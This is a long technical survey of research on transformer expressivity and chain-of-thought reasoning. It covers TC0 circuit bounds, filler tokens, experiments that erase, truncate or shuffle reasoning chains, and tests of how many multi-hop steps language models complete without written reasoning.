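Filler tokens, such as a row of dots before the answer, also make the text longer but don't feed intermediate results back into the model. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, explain why the TC0 bound still holds. A circuit of fixed depth, with size polynomial in the length of the text, can simulate one pass. If the number of dots is polynomial in the input length n, the depth stays the same and the size is still polynomial in n, because a polynomial of a polynomial is a polynomial.

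*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) gives a construction that evaluates circuits using one filler token for each gate and one for each wire. Each level of the circuit takes two transformer layers, one to copy values along the wires and one to combine them at the gates. In the five-gate circuit, gates 4 and 6 run at the same time, but the four levels still take eight layers. A hundred gates side by side would need only two layers, while a hundred in a row would need two hundred. If the model instead writes one token per gate, the same few layers can handle both.

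London and Kanade proved that filler tokens can't replace depth in constant-precision models. For any number of layers, some deeper model can solve problems that the shallower model can't, even if the shallower model gets polynomially many filler tokens.

Filler does help with problems that need a lot of parallel work. Pfau and colleagues tested this with 3SUM, the task of deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item is a row of digits, and addition drops the carries, so 7 + 3 gives 0. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items add up to 00. Checking every triple in a list of n items takes about n³ operations, while a layer of attention compares only pairs. Each filler dot can store the sum of one pair, so one dot holds 73 + 27 = 90. In the next layer, attention matches that dot with 10, which brings the sum to 00. The final position then checks whether any dot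 was part of a zero sum.

On lists of twelve items, small four-layer transformers reached 100% accuracy with filler tokens. Without them, accuracy was 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data. Pfau and colleagues noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of the time, gained nothing from filler tokens on standard benchmarks. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) has since found frontier-scale models carrying out multi-step reasoning over filler tokens.

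Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) later established the limit of this parallel work in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proving that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. To go beyond TC0, their models repeat a block of layers more times for longer inputs. Filler tokens therefore correspond to a circuit's width, and repeated layers to its depth. Their proofs used an idealised form of attention, but Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, obtained the same complexity classes with standard attention and with hidden states of different sizes. Only numerical precision and depth affected which problems the models could solve.

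It is less clear how much of TC0 a model can reach without filler. London and Kanade proved that, at constant precision, filler lets a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't. They couldn't prove the same at log precision, because that would require stronger lower bounds on TC0 circuits than anyone has proved.

### What training finds

The constructions for written steps, like those for a single pass, do not show that training will find suitable weights. But training with a chain of thought can succeed on some tasks where training on answers alone fails, even though a single pass could compute the answer.

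Parity is the clearest case. One layer can compute it in principle, but transformers trained on answers without steps struggle with long strings. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped, which for parity is all of them. Hahn and Rofin had shown that a transformer can represent such a function only with weights so finely tuned that small changes to them break it, and training rarely finds such weights when the input is long. If the model writes the running parity after every bit, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit.

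A chain used in training therefore gives a model both extra serial depth and labels for the intermediate results. Li and colleagues separated these effects by comparing two conditions. In one, models learned to write the intermediate results and read them back. In the other, called "hint", models learned to predict the same results at the input positions but never read them back.

On addition modulo 7, which can be computed in parallel, shallow models with hints did well at moderate lengths, although models with a chain did better, especially on long inputs. Hints did not make up for missing depth on shuffles of five objects. Models with hints mostly stayed around 20% accuracy, no better than guessing one of five positions, while models with a chain solved the task.

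London and Kanade found that labels can also be necessary. They trained two-layer transformers on the parity of strings of 20 to 300 bits. When the only label was the final answer, no model beat chance at any length, with or without filler. The models with filler began to learn once each filler token had its own label for whether the string contained at least one 1, at least two, and so on. These models never read back a result, so the labels made the task learnable without adding serial depth. But labels were not enough on their own, since models without filler, which learned from running parities instead, had fallen to chance by 100 bits.

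The type of intermediate step in the training data also matters. In the 3SUM experiments, models trained only on dots and final answers stayed at about 71% on lists of fourteen items, the same as models without filler. Models learned to use the dots when half of the training examples had written chains listing the sums of pairs, which can be computed in any order. When later steps in the chains depended on earlier ones, models failed to learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs. Pfau and colleagues point out that most written reasoning has such dependent steps, so training on ordinary text may be a poor way to teach models hidden parallel computation.

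Amiri and colleagues also cite several proofs that intermediate steps help with a harder version of parity, in which only an unknown subset of the bits counts. Thirty bits have about a billion subsets, and the final answer reveals almost nothing about which one is right. Written steps let a model find the subset piece by piece.

### Why skipped steps are hard to learn

*Chain Of Thought Compression* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind the circuit theorem) uses this last task to build a theory of what happens when training removes steps from a chain. It represents each bit as +1 or −1, so that parity becomes a product. Suppose the answer is a·b·c·d. With a chain, the model first writes p = a·b and q = c·d, and then p·q, so each step depends on two values. Without p and q, the answer depends on all four values jointly. A model that has found any three of the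 four relevant bits still does no better than chance, so training barely rewards partial progress.

An interaction has order r when r values matter jointly. In a text of m tokens, the part of the training signal that points to the right inputs shrinks like m^(−r). The noise from having only n training examples is about 1/(m√n), ignoring a logarithmic factor. For the signal to exceed the noise, √n must be larger than m^(r−1), so the number of examples has to grow like m^(2(r−1)). With m = 16, an interaction of order 2 needs on the scale of 256 examples, and one of order 4 needs about 17 million. When a chain combines values in pairs, skipping one level raises the order from 2 to 4, and skipping two raises it to 8.

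The theory also explains why some steps are easy to skip. A model could conclude that the Louvre is in Europe by going through Paris and France, but "Louvre" alone is a strong clue to "Europe". Dropping the middle steps keeps the order low and shortens the text, which strengthens the signal. In arithmetic, the result usually depends on all the numbers together. Li, Li and colleagues looked for this contrast in StrategyQA, a commonsense dataset, and GSM8K, a mathematical one. They estimated how much a combination of words reveals about the answer beyond what smaller combinations do. Large combinations remained informative in the mathematical problems but added little in the commonsense ones.

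They then trained models on 16-bit parity and replaced more and more of the written steps with placeholders. The number of training steps needed for perfect accuracy rose to 314,000. With an added classifier that had to recover each missing result from the placeholder's hidden state, that number never exceeded 33,400. The placeholders are learned vectors that are the same for every problem. Like dots, they add no serial depth, so the speed-up came from the labels used to train the classifier.

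A similar method worked on short stories that encode logic puzzles of 3 to 10 hops. The language model Qwen3 4B scored 100% when it wrote out the steps. When the steps were compressed, it averaged 77.9% with plain placeholders and 95.0% with placeholders trained to resemble the hidden states of the written steps.

The proof covers only parity, in a model with one attention layer and an MLP designed for the task, so the exact growth rates may not hold for large language models. Better labels can help a model find a solution that fits into its layers, and ten hops may well fit into a model with dozens of layers. But the circuit results imply that a problem with too many dependent steps has no solution that fits, whatever the labels.

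## What happens when the chain is erased, cut or shuffled

If a problem has too many dependent steps for one pass, a model that solves it with a chain of thought should fail without the chain. The circuit bounds rule out only perfect solutions, so they do not predict how much accuracy will drop. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) turns the bounds into statements about accuracy and tests them by erasing, cutting and scrambling the chains of trained models.

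The central idea is a task's ceiling, the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on randomly drawn inputs. "Shallow" here means in TC0, or in AC0 for models with constant precision. A single pass could in principle find the answer every time if the ceiling is 100%, but it is no better than guessing if the ceiling equals a guesser's accuracy.

### Three theorems and one assumption

The theorems all use the fact that running a model a fixed number of times still amounts to a shallow circuit, because stacking a few fixed-depth circuits gives another fixed-depth circuit.

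The Necessity theorem covers erasing, which means replacing a finished chain with text that does not depend on it, such as filler tokens or a copy of the question. None of the work done in the chain then reaches the answer, however many passes the model used to write it. The answer comes from a simple rule for producing the replacement, followed by one pass. Together these form a shallow circuit, so accuracy can't exceed the ceiling.

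The Depth theorem concerns imitations of the model's chains written by a shallow circuit. The difference between the imitations and the real chains is measured by η, which is 0 if the two sets are statistically identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Feeding the imitations to the model changes its accuracy by at most η. But the imitations don't depend on the original chains they replace, so by the Necessity theorem the resulting accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. If a model scores 90% on a task with a ceiling of 20%, every shallow imitation of its chains therefore has an η of at least 0.7. The tokens in such a model's chains must build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input. How fast that number must grow is an open question. For lists of n shuffles of five cups, He and colleagues conjecture a chain length of at least about n/log n.

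The Locality theorem is about the end of the chain. The model produces its answer in one pass over the question and the chain. Because that pass is a shallow circuit, all the serial work must be complete by the time the chain ends.

The theorems need no unproved conjecture, since they rest only on the proven limit on a single pass, but they don't supply any numbers. Finding the ceiling for a particular task requires showing that shallow circuits do badly on it. He and colleagues do this for word problems by assuming the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. For models with constant precision, they can instead use parity, which has a ceiling barely above 50% on long inputs, a result proven without the conjecture.

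The main test case is A5, the group of 60 even shuffles of five cups, where a random guess is right one time in 60. If the conjecture holds, no shallow circuit does noticeably better than guessing on long random lists. The proof disguises any list g₁, g₂, …, gₙ by picking random shuffles h₀, h₁, …, hₙ and replacing each gᵢ with "undo hᵢ₋₁, then gᵢ, then hᵢ". The new list looks completely random, but in its product each inner random shuffle is immediately undone. This leaves "undo h₀, then the true product, then hₙ", from which the true product is easy to recover. If a circuit did slightly better than guessing on random lists, it could be run on many disguises of the same list in parallel, and combining the results would give the right answer for every list. That would put the A5 problem in TC0, contradicting the conjecture.

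The proof fails for S5, the group of all 120 shuffles, because a circuit can count the odd shuffles in the list. That count shows whether the product is odd or even, which rules out half of the candidates. The ceiling for S5 is therefore 1/60, twice the score of random guessing.

Like the earlier bounds, these ceilings hold only for sufficiently long lists, so an eight-layer model that beats 1/60 on lists of 64 elements does not contradict them.

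### Small transformers with and without a chain

He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on A5. Those that learned to write the running product after every element scored 100% at every length up to 128. Replacing the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template reduced their accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the final answer, reached 71% to 80% with their chain and also dropped to the level of guessing without it.

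Other models learned to answer without a chain, though their training still gave them the correct running product as a label at every position. He et al. found that a model with two layers computed the running product with at least 90% accuracy up to about 8 elements into the list, one with four layers up to about 30, and one with eight layers up to about 110. Each layer therefore handles far more than one element, as expected if layers merge neighbouring elements in parallel. The line that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their own models on the same group gives only about 31 elements for eight layers, though with a stricter threshold of 95%. The number of elements a model can handle in one pass evidently depends on the training set-up as well as the number of layers.

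In another experiment, four-layer models were trained to write only every k-th running product. They did no better than guessing, even when they skipped only every other product. Depth can't explain that failure, because each step combines only three elements (the last written product and two new ones), and four layers had managed about 30 without any chain. More likely, training struggled because each step depends on three values jointly instead of two. He and colleagues take the result as evidence that a chain helps only if its length grows with the input, but a chain with half of the products does grow with the input.

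### A collapse without a depth limit

The Necessity theorem sets only an upper limit on accuracy without a chain, so a model can still fall to guessing on a task that a single pass could solve perfectly. He and colleagues showed this with two control groups. Both have 60 elements, like A5, but are solvable, so their upper limit is 100%. Z60 is addition modulo 60, like adding minutes on a clock. A4×Z5 combines even shuffles of four cups with addition modulo 5.

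| Group | Ceiling | Small model trained without a chain, 128 elements | Small model with its chain erased | Qwen3-32B, 4 elements: full chain | Qwen3-32B, 4 elements: chain erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 1/60 | about 1/60 | about 1/60 | 62% | 1% |
| A4×Z5 | 1 | about 1/4 | about 1/60 | 65% | 3% |
| Z60 | 1 | about 1 | about 1/60 | 60% | 1% |

The Z60 row shows the clearest contrast. Models trained without a chain solved the task, but models of the same design trained with a chain could not solve it once the chain was removed. The same happened on parity, where 15 of 18 training runs without a chain reached at least 99.7% accuracy, but erasing the chain of a model trained with one left it at about 50%. On A4×Z5, the models trained without a chain learned only the part of the answer that can be found by counting, which narrows it down to four candidates, and guessed among those.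 A shallow circuit for the rest exists, but the models never learned it.

The open-weight Qwen3 models received the same problems in words, as an object that starts in one of 60 orientations and goes through a list of rotations. The prompt spelled out the effect of every rotation. With the chain erased, models from 4 to 32 billion parameters did about as badly on the solvable groups as on A5. He and colleagues had expected almost no loss on the solvable groups, but write that this expectation "did not hold". Limited serial depth is an unlikely cause, since the smallest of these models has 36 layers and the lists had as few as four elements. A small model needed only two layers to track eight elements. The Qwen3 models seem to have learned to work through such a list only in writing. Their drop in accuracy on A5 is consistent with the theorem, but the controls show that it would have occurred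 without any depth limit.

### Reading the answer from a damaged chain

The limit on how deeply a model can reason in one pass is unknown for mathematical benchmarks. He et al. let four reasoning models write their chains, edited the text, and forced an immediate answer by closing the reasoning section and adding words that introduce the final result. Replacing the chain with filler lowered the models' scores by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On AIME, a harder competition, Qwen3-32B's score fell by 82 points on one year's problems and 69 on another's.

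When given only the first part of the chain, Qwen3-32B rarely seemed to complete the rest in a single pass. With 25%, 50% and 75% of the chain, it answered 13%, 33% and 60% of the 2024 AIME problems correctly, but the part it was given already contained the right answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases.

Shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, whereas shuffling its tokens did as much harm as erasing the chain. The first result fits the Locality theorem well, because the model only has to find the sentence that states the answer, which is a shallow task. To explain the second, He et al. argue that the model would have to put the tokens back in order, which they call serial work. None of their theorems proves this, and their own overview of circuit classes lists sorting as a TC0 problem, although restoring the order of a text is not the same as sorting by a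 known key.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, ran a similar test on larger models and added a step in between, shuffling whole words. These are their results on the 2025 AIME:

| Condition | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact chain | 78% | 91% | 89% |
| Lines shuffled | 78% | 91% | 90% |
| Words shuffled | 78% | 62% | 90% |
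| Tokens shuffled | 1% | 3% | 16% |
| No chain, forced answer | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| No chain, free to write | 28% | 7% | 46% |

Shuffling all the words destroys the order of the argument as thoroughly as shuffling tokens does, but two of the three models performed just as well afterwards, so they did not need to restore the order. The third, GPT-OSS, lost 29 points, so order does matter for that model. Token shuffling probably causes a collapse because it breaks up words and numbers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the word is the smallest unit that has to stay intact.

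The models mostly use the numbers in the chain. When Chen and colleagues masked every letter in GPT-OSS's chains, its accuracy rose from 91% to 96%, and when they masked every digit, it fell to zero. Masking only the correct answer wherever it occurred lowered accuracy by 18 points. The model could still get most problems right by redoing the last calculation before the answer, which was usually left in the chain. These experiments tested how the model reads a finished chain, so they do not show that it could have found the numbers without writing the prose around them.

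The last two rows of the table point to a problem with all such edits. A model that can write freely after the edit reasons again, so only a forced answer isolates the final pass. But a reasoning model has rarely had to answer immediately after filler or scrambled text, and it may do worse on such input than a single pass allows. He and colleagues illustrate this with two hand-built models that write identical chains. One answers with the most frequent token in the chain. The other does the same if the chain is properly formed, and otherwise gives a fixed answer. After a token shuffle, the first still scored 100%, while the second scored under 2%. He and colleagues conclude that we can't infer anything about the chain itself from a loss of accuracy after shuffling or cutting, though they disregard this warning when they explain the token shuffle on AIME.

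### Which problems gain from a chain

Asking for a direct answer from the start avoids strange inputs. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared direct answers with written reasoning in three models that had no special training in long reasoning. Direct answers could use up to 32 tokens on most benchmarks, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval, where the model has to write a short program. Answers with written reasoning could use up to 2,048. The table gives the accuracy of direct answers first, then of answers with a chain.

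| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23% → 91% | 14% → 74% | 40% → 94% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 17% → 84% | 5% → 63% | 32% → 87% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 74% → 79% | 69% → 71% | 82% → 84% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 91% → 91% | 82% → 86% | 95% → 95% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74% → 46% | 52% → 61% | 62% → 85% |

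The gain in mathematics was between 54 and 68 points, and in the multiple-choice tests it was never more than 5. Memorised answers don't explain the gain on GSM8K, which was still 60 to 65 points on versions of the problems with new names and numbers. They might explain the small gains on MMLU and ARC, where the models may have seen the questions in training and had little room to improve. Kurtulush had predicted that a chain would hurt on these two tests, and an early draft reported that it did, but the scoring software had wrongly taken the first capital letter of the reasoning as the answer. After the corrections, the smallest model still lost 29 points in programming, which Kurtulush doesn't explain.

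Within GSM8K, the gain from the chain grew with the number of calculations in the solution. Qwen-2.5-32B's direct answers were right for 54% of problems with one calculation, 18% of those with four to six, and 7% of those with seven or more, though that last group has only 14 problems. With a chain, accuracy stayed between 91% and 98%. Direct-answer accuracy declined similarly on MATH. The breakdown for programming is unusable because its direct-answer scores average 16%, which was the overall figure before Kurtulush corrected a second scoring error. The correct figure is 62%.

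A limit on serial depth would produce this pattern, but it can't explain all the errors. A single calculation should fit easily into 64 layers, yet without a chain the model got almost half of the single-calculation problems wrong. The theorem that inspired the study, by Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu, doesn't support this explanation at this scale either. It relies on no unproved conjecture, but by Kurtulush's calculation it guarantees failure in these models only for prompts of more than 10^(10^34) tokens. Kurtulush also notes that the two conditions differ in total computation, so the gain may not come from serial depth specifically.

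### Are written steps decorative?

A model may need a chain and still not use every step in it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct multi-step solutions by Gemma-2-9B, altered one step in each, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. In one example, a girl with five apples buys three more, but the altered step reads "buys 7 more" and gives a total of 12. The model can carry on with 12, point out the mistake, or silently continue with 8.

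Across 21,238 continuations, the altered step led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in long arithmetic expressions, the rate was 64.5%. They conclude that the final answer doesn't depend on the chain when a task is easy for the model, but comes to depend on it as tasks get harder. They attribute 98.8% of the variation explained by their statistical model to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of alteration.

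That split understates how much the type of alteration matters. In the long arithmetic expressions, misleading text caused a wrong answer in 18.6% of cases, compared with 64.5% for changed numbers. The rate for BIG-Bench Hard is also probably too high. In a random sample that two people checked by hand, it fell from 44% to 24%, though it remained above the rates for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%). The pattern held in Llama-3.1-8B but was much weaker in a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained specially for reasoning. On BIG-Bench Hard, the altered step caused that model to answer wrongly in 16.8% of cases, even though it originally solved only a fifth of the problems.

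The larger problem is the word "decorative", because a model can need a chain even when altering a step rarely misleads it. Both this study and Kurtulush's tested Llama-3.1-8B, and the chain helped more on the benchmark where altered steps did less damage. On GSM8K, a chain raised the model's accuracy by 60 points, yet an altered step misled it in only 12% of cases. On MMLU, the figures were less than 3 points and 63%.

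The model can ignore an altered step in the apples problem because the question is still in the prompt, so it can work out 5 + 3 again in one pass and then continue writing. It can do without any one step because each is easy to redo, but it can't redo all of them in a single pass. On MMLU, many of the alterations assert a wrong option, and a model can adopt that claim even if it never needed to reason in writing. Altering a step therefore measures how readily a model accepts inserted text, not whether it needs a chain. Jia and Mu note that a model may ignore an altered step even when its chain reflects its real computation.

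Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared two ways of altering the same reasoning step in problems that require two to six lookups in a list of facts about invented names. They either changed the name written in the step, or left the text alone and replaced the hidden states at that name with those from a run in which the step had a different result (patching). They then counted how often the final answer changed to the one that the new name implies. For Qwen3-4B, the rate was 88% with edited text and 77% with patching. They infer that editing text exaggerates how much a model relies on its steps. But patching the original fact in the prompt, which the model certainly needs, worked only 83% of the time, so part of the gap may come from patches that do not fully take effect.

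The smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, was an exception to the rule that models rely more on their reasoning steps when problems are harder. Its patching success rate fell from 68% on problems with two lookups to 30% on problems with six.

The strongest evidence for decorative steps in large models comes from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately after it, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too, then averaged the two effects. On MATH, about 35% of steps had almost no effect in Kimi-K2.6, which has around a trillion parameters, and nearly 60% had almost no effect in Qwen3.6-35B.

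A step can score low and still be needed. In the puzzle about A and E, changing the first conclusion, B, would hardly affect the answer if the model had to give it immediately afterwards, because the model might not be able to get from B to E in one pass anyway. The next step would still depend on B. Consistent with this, later steps scored higher on average. Zhao and colleagues also found that accuracy largely held up when they deleted the lower-scoring half of the steps, but the half that remains of a finished chain may already state the answer.

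Their training experiment avoids both objections, because the model had to write new chains. After training on 300 shortened examples, Nemotron3-Nano-30B used 488 tokens per MATH problem instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%, so about a third of its original text was dispensable. This is consistent with the Depth theorem, because a chain may contain any amount of text that a shallow circuit could fill in from the rest.

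## How many steps models complete without writing

The experiments on damaged chains show that models rely on written steps, but not how many steps they can complete without writing. To measure that, researchers ask questions with a known number of dependent steps, or hops, and accept only an immediate answer. The results depend heavily on whether the model has to recall the facts from its weights, the numbers set in training, or can find them in the prompt.

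### Recalling two facts in a row

The question "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" takes two hops, from the actor to 1984 and from 1984 to the United States. Researchers call the intermediate result, 1984, the bridge entity. But a model could answer correctly without making either hop, because Johansson's name often appears near "United States" in training text, and the United States is a good guess for any question about a host country.

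Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test that avoids these shortcuts. They dropped every question whose starting name and answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. They also excluded cases in which a model answered correctly even with the name left out of the question. They scored each model only on questions for which it knew both facts separately.

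Under these conditions, GPT-4o got 7.6% of the questions right when it answered directly and 92.8% when it wrote out a chain of thought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at direct answers, scored 8.4%. Scores were about three times as high on a similar set of questions without the precautions, so much of the apparent two-hop ability in earlier tests probably came from shortcuts.

Accuracy varied widely by type of question. GPT-4o scored 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of someone's country of birth, but only 5.7% when it was a year. Years are the bridge in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions, so they largely determine the overall score. Both types take two hops and the model has the same layers for both, so the number of hops can't explain the gap. Yang and colleagues suspect that training text more often presents facts about a country together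 than facts about a year.

They also looked at OLMo 7B, a small model whose training text is public, so they could confirm that the starting name and the answer never occurred in the same training sequence. OLMo could recall both facts for 110 questions and answered 13 of them correctly at some point in training. In 12 of those cases, it had learned both facts before it answered correctly. Small models can therefore combine recalled facts, but they do so rarely.

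### Facts learned in fine-tuning

Testing models on invented facts is a stricter way to rule out shortcuts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four already trained models on statements about fictional people. A model might learn from one document that Russ is married to Hay, and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question then asks where Russ's spouse was born.

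For 450 of these 693 pairs of facts, training included the two-hop question with its answer, both with and without a chain, so the models had examples of how to combine facts. The other 243 pairs served as the test. All four models, including GPT-4o, recalled the single facts and could usually combine them in writing, but their direct answers were no better than chance.

A further experiment in a 2025 revision of the paper shows that this failure is not a basic inability. This time only the first fact was invented. For example, Llama 3 8B learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name the creator of that person's favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly without a chain. When asked for the second fact alone, it was right only about 65% of the time, so it answered nearly a third of the questions it had the knowledge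 to answer. No shortcut could have helped, because the person had not appeared in any earlier text.

Llama 3 also scored above zero on two invented facts when both had appeared in the same training document or both were in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues were surprised by the success with one natural fact and did not explain it.

### From two hops to four

Models from 2025 completed more steps without writing. Around the start of 2026, a new set of questions tested them on up to four hops through facts they already knew. A two-hop question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. A three-hop question takes the atomic number of iodine, adds 1900 to get a year, and asks on what day of the month that year's Nobel laureate in physics was born. Such combinations are unlikely to appear in training text, and always giving the most common answer would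 score below 5%. Claude Opus 4.5 got 97% of the questions right when it could reason in writing, so it knew the facts needed for nearly all of them.

| Direct answers, around the start of 2026 | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The filler was a count from 1 to 300, placed after the question. GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered only 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

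The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain than the others. Google offers no setting that turns off the model's reasoning, so the test supplied the beginning of the reply and counted any reply that came with reasoning text as wrong. Hidden written reasoning could still have raised the scores if the service that relayed the requests sometimes failed to pass on that text. This is unlikely, because the test limited replies to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and because the model did not score much above chance on four hops, which it should have done if it was reasoning in writing. The unusual set-up might also have lowered the scores.

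Filler adds no layers, so if Gemini answered a three-hop question correctly only when filler was added, it must already have had enough layers for three hops. The extra positions may have let it do more lookups in parallel, but these scores don't show what it used them for. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. Every word in the second copy can draw on the whole question, while words in the first can draw only on those before them.

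Two related tests separate the number of facts from the number of dependent steps. In the first, the model had to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Leonhard Euler died. Neither lookup needs the result of the other, so the model can do both at once. Opus 4.5 scored 86% on such sums when the prompt repeated the question five times, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 89% with filler. In the second test, the model also had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum. This one extra lookup, which depends on the sum, cut Opus 4.5's score to 7% and Gemini 3 Pro's to 36%.

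A model's score on two-hop questions also depends on the kinds of facts the questions involve. On a narrower set, with facts that seemed more familiar, Opus 4 scored 52%, up from 31% on the broader set, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 53%, down from 60%.

These figures are also not a fixed limit. Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was much better than the company's GPT-5.6 Sol at multi-hop questions without a chain of thought. On a set of problems where Sol did badly throughout, Astra did well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest. The problems were chosen to show this contrast, so they don't give a success rate comparable to those in the table.

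### When the facts are in the prompt

Opus 4.5 did much better when it didn't have to recall anything. In another test from around the start of 2026, the prompt contained a table for each hop, such as a list of physics laureates by year. With the question and tables repeated, the model was perfect on two and three hops and scored above 75% on four. On recalled facts it had done worse than Opus 4, which reached only 31% and 7%. The table task is simple in other ways, though, since each hop only requires the model to find an exact match in a list and read the entry beside it.

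Logical deduction is harder, because the model must work out which of many rules apply. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, gave facts and rules to open models with about 30 billion parameters and asked whether a statement followed. In one type of problem, direct answers were no better than guessing once the proof depth reached two, even though the prompt contained everything needed. With a chain of thought, Qwen3 30B stayed above 90% accuracy at depths of up to six.

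Training can greatly improve how well models answer without writing out steps. Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers from scratch on problems with at most 30 statements, a proof depth of up to six, and one to three conditions per rule. The models learned both to answer each problem directly and to write out a proof. The training data included pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers, which made guessing from surface features less effective. Each token of the problem could attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, unlike in an ordinary language model.

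The test problems had a different structure from those in training. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Layers | Depth up to 6: direct | Depth up to 6: chain | Depth 7 to 12: direct | Depth 7 to 12: chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 97.4% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 98.7% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 81.8% | 98.3% |
| 96 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 77.8% | 96.0% |
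| 128 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

At each depth used in training, direct answers from models with at least 48 layers scored within one percentage point of answers with a chain. On deeper problems, adding layers reduced the gap from 24 points to 5, so Vompa and Tammet conclude that a chain remains necessary for depths beyond those in training. One exception was deep problems of the same random type as in training but with up to 60 statements, on which the 128-layer model scored 88.9% directly and 81.0% with a chain. A written proof can go wrong at any step, and there are more chances for error in larger problems.

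These gains depended on training as well as the number of layers. On problems with a depth of up to six, a 32-layer model scored 61.6% when trained only on direct answers and 99.6% when it also learned to write proofs. A model that applies one round of rules per layer should need about six layers for a depth of six, but closing the gap took 48 layers.

The number of conditions per rule made a large difference. The doubling shortcut works well for rules with one condition, but with three the model may have to apply the rules round by round. At a proof depth of six, the direct scores fit this account:

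| Layers | One condition per rule | Three conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 59% |
| 4 | 92% | 60% |
| 8 | 95% | 81% |

With three conditions, models with two and four layers did little better than guessing, and only the model with more than six layers did well. The two-layer model's high score on the simpler rules probably came partly from guessing, since two layers could hardly complete six steps even if each layer doubled the number of steps completed.

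### Why a recalled fact has to come at the right layer

A model can read a rule in the prompt at any layer, because every layer attends to the text. It can also combine two rules before working out which of them it needs. Recalling facts is more restricted because models store them mostly in the MLPs of a few neighbouring layers, according to earlier research cited by Balesni and colleagues. Suppose a model has to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". If it finds "John Lennon" in layer 20 but the fact about Lennon's spouse is stored in layer 10, the pass has already gone past the layer where it could have used the name. Writing "John Lennon" solves the problem because the next pass starts again from layer 1.

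Joining facts in advance is also much harder in recall. "The teacher of" and "the instructor of" both stand for a different fact about each person, so a model would need something like a table with an entry for every person to combine them before the person in the question is identified.

However, the order of storage can't fully explain the failures. Balesni and colleagues reason that if training placed facts in random layers, two facts would be in the right order about half the time. Direct accuracy should then be around 50%, or higher if the model keeps copies of some facts in several layers, but it was at chance. They also forced the right order by training only layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second, and the model still failed to combine them.

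They suspect that the model represents Hay differently in the two facts. When it learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to represent Hay as a word it is about to write, but when it learns where Hay was born, it starts from Hay as a word it has just read. The first representation may not trigger the second lookup, whereas writing the name turns the output into an input. They trained Llama 3 to represent the bridge entity in a middle layer, but it learned to do so only for the training questions, so the experiment couldn't show whether the second lookup would have worked.

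### What additional recalled hops cost

If a model must recall each fact at a later layer than the one before, the number of layers it needs should grow steadily with the number of hops. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, tested this with small models based on GPT-2, trained from scratch on invented facts about people, such as who is whose teacher or instructor. They varied the number of layers and gave each task enough data for a 12-layer model. Guessing would score about 2%.

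| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

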